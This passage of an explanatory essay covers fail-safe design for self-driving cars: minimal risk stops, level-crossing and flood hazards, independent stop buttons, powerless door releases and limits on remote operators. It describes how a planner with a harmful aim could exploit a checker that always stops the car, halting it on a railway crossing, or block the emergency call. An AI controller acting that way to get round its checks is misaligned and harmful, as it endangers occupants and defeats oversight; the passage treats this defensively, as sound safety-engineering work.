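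Most of the designs above require the car to be able to stop. A car that can't safely keep driving makes a *minimal risk stop*, which means stopping where it puts its occupants and other people in the least danger. The best place depends on which systems still work. If only the planner has failed, the backup may be able to follow the lane to the hard shoulder. If the sensors have failed too, it may have to stop in the lane, using a path stored before the failure. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres to stop, so on a bend the backup has to steer as well as brake.

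*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) extends RSS to this kind of problem with a logic for proving that a car remains safe as it falls back from one mode of driving to another. The paper applies the logic to a car that has to pull over. Its architecture treats the main controller as a black box, so the proof doesn't depend on the controller's goals.

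But in some places, stopping at all is dangerous. A car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and one that stops in a tunnel fire leaves its passengers in the smoke. Stopping at the edge of a flood is the right response, but stopping in the water may trap the passengers as the level rises. Waymo's flooded-lane recall concerned a car that slowed down and drove in, so a backup system that took over a few seconds later would have had to get the car out.

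A planner with a harmful aim could exploit a checker that always responds by stopping the car. It could wait until the car was on a railway crossing and then send an obviously dangerous command. The checker would reject the command and the backup would stop the car in front of a train, both working as their designers intended.

The solution is to account for such places when defining the recovery region. Before the car enters a level crossing, the checker should confirm there is enough empty road on the far side. If something fails while the car is on the rails, the backup drives it across before stopping. If the car needs 20 metres to get clear and is moving at 5 metres per second, the backup must be able to steer and drive for four seconds, which is harder to guarantee than braking. The checker also needs a map or a sensor that identifies the crossing, and an out-of-date map could bring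 back the original problem.

No list of dangerous stopping places will be complete, because a stretch of road that is safe at noon may be flooded by evening. This is a good reason to give occupants some influence over where the car stops and a way to get out.

### What occupants need

Occupants need a stop control that works even if the planner doesn't act on it. In the earlier comparison of two cars, car B had a small separate controller that braked if the car hadn't begun to slow within two seconds. At 30 metres per second, the car would travel 60 metres in those two seconds and another 112.5 while braking at 4 m/s². The car takes much longer to stop than it would in an emergency stop, but drivers behind have more time to react, and the planner can still choose a better place to stop if it responds promptly.

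The designers shouldn't trust the occupant completely either. Chen and Shin use aviation examples to show the danger of always giving priority to either the software or the human. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software overrode the pilots because of a faulty sensor. Boeing's fix stops the software from overriding the pilots, but it also leaves a pilot free to crash deliberately, as one did on Germanwings flight 9525.

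Sha's example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button is more useful for thinking about passengers. Nobody can verify that a patient will use the button safely, and the drug can kill, so the whole system has to be safe whatever the patient does. A car's stop button can follow the same principle. The passenger can always make the car stop but can't make it swerve or brake at full force, and the backup system drives clear of any level crossing before stopping. A drunk passenger could then cause an annoying and occasionally dangerous stop, but not much more.

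The stop button must have its own wiring to the backup controller, which must be able to operate the brakes without the planner. The backup should also cut power to the motors so that the planner can't drive the car against the brakes. Engineers can test this system on a closed track with a planner that ignores every request to stop, so they don't have to judge whether the real planner would deliberately harm its occupants.

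Doors need to open without electricity or software. Occupants are much more likely to need this because of a dead battery than a hostile planner, as when Waymo's cars ran out of power after the fireworks in July 2026. The Cybercab's mechanical lever works without power, but a handle that always works also lets a child open the door at speed. To reduce that risk, a car could use a catch that resists the handle above walking pace and needs power to stay closed, so that it releases if the battery dies. The catch should take the speed from the wheels, not from the planner, and an occupant should be able to overcome it with a second, deliberate pull.

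A working latch may not be enough in a flood. If water stands half a metre up the outside of a door one metre wide and the cabin is still dry, the total force on the door is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1000 \times 9.8 \times 0.5^2 \times 1 \approx 1{,}200 \text{ newtons}$$

An occupant pushing at the edge furthest from the hinges needs about half that force, roughly the weight of a 60-kilogram person. Many people couldn't manage this while sitting down. The car therefore also needs a window that opens without power, or one that an occupant can break with a tool kept within reach.

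Finally, occupants need someone outside the car who can help but has limited authority. A remote operator may notice that the stopping place is flooding or that a passenger has collapsed. The operator should be able to start a minimal risk stop and unlock the doors without relying on the planner. The emergency call should have its own connection, because a planner that controlled the only connection could block the call.

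The operator should not be able to switch off the checker. Operators make mistakes, as the remote assistant in Austin did when asked about the school bus's signals, and an attacker may impersonate one. If an operator tells a car to go ahead, the checker should test the resulting command like any other. The power to stop cars also needs a limit, because someone who stopped a whole fleet at once could leave hundreds of passengers stationary in moving traffic. An operator could stop one car at a time but need a colleague's approval to stop many. Each car would still choose a stopping place using its own map and sensors.
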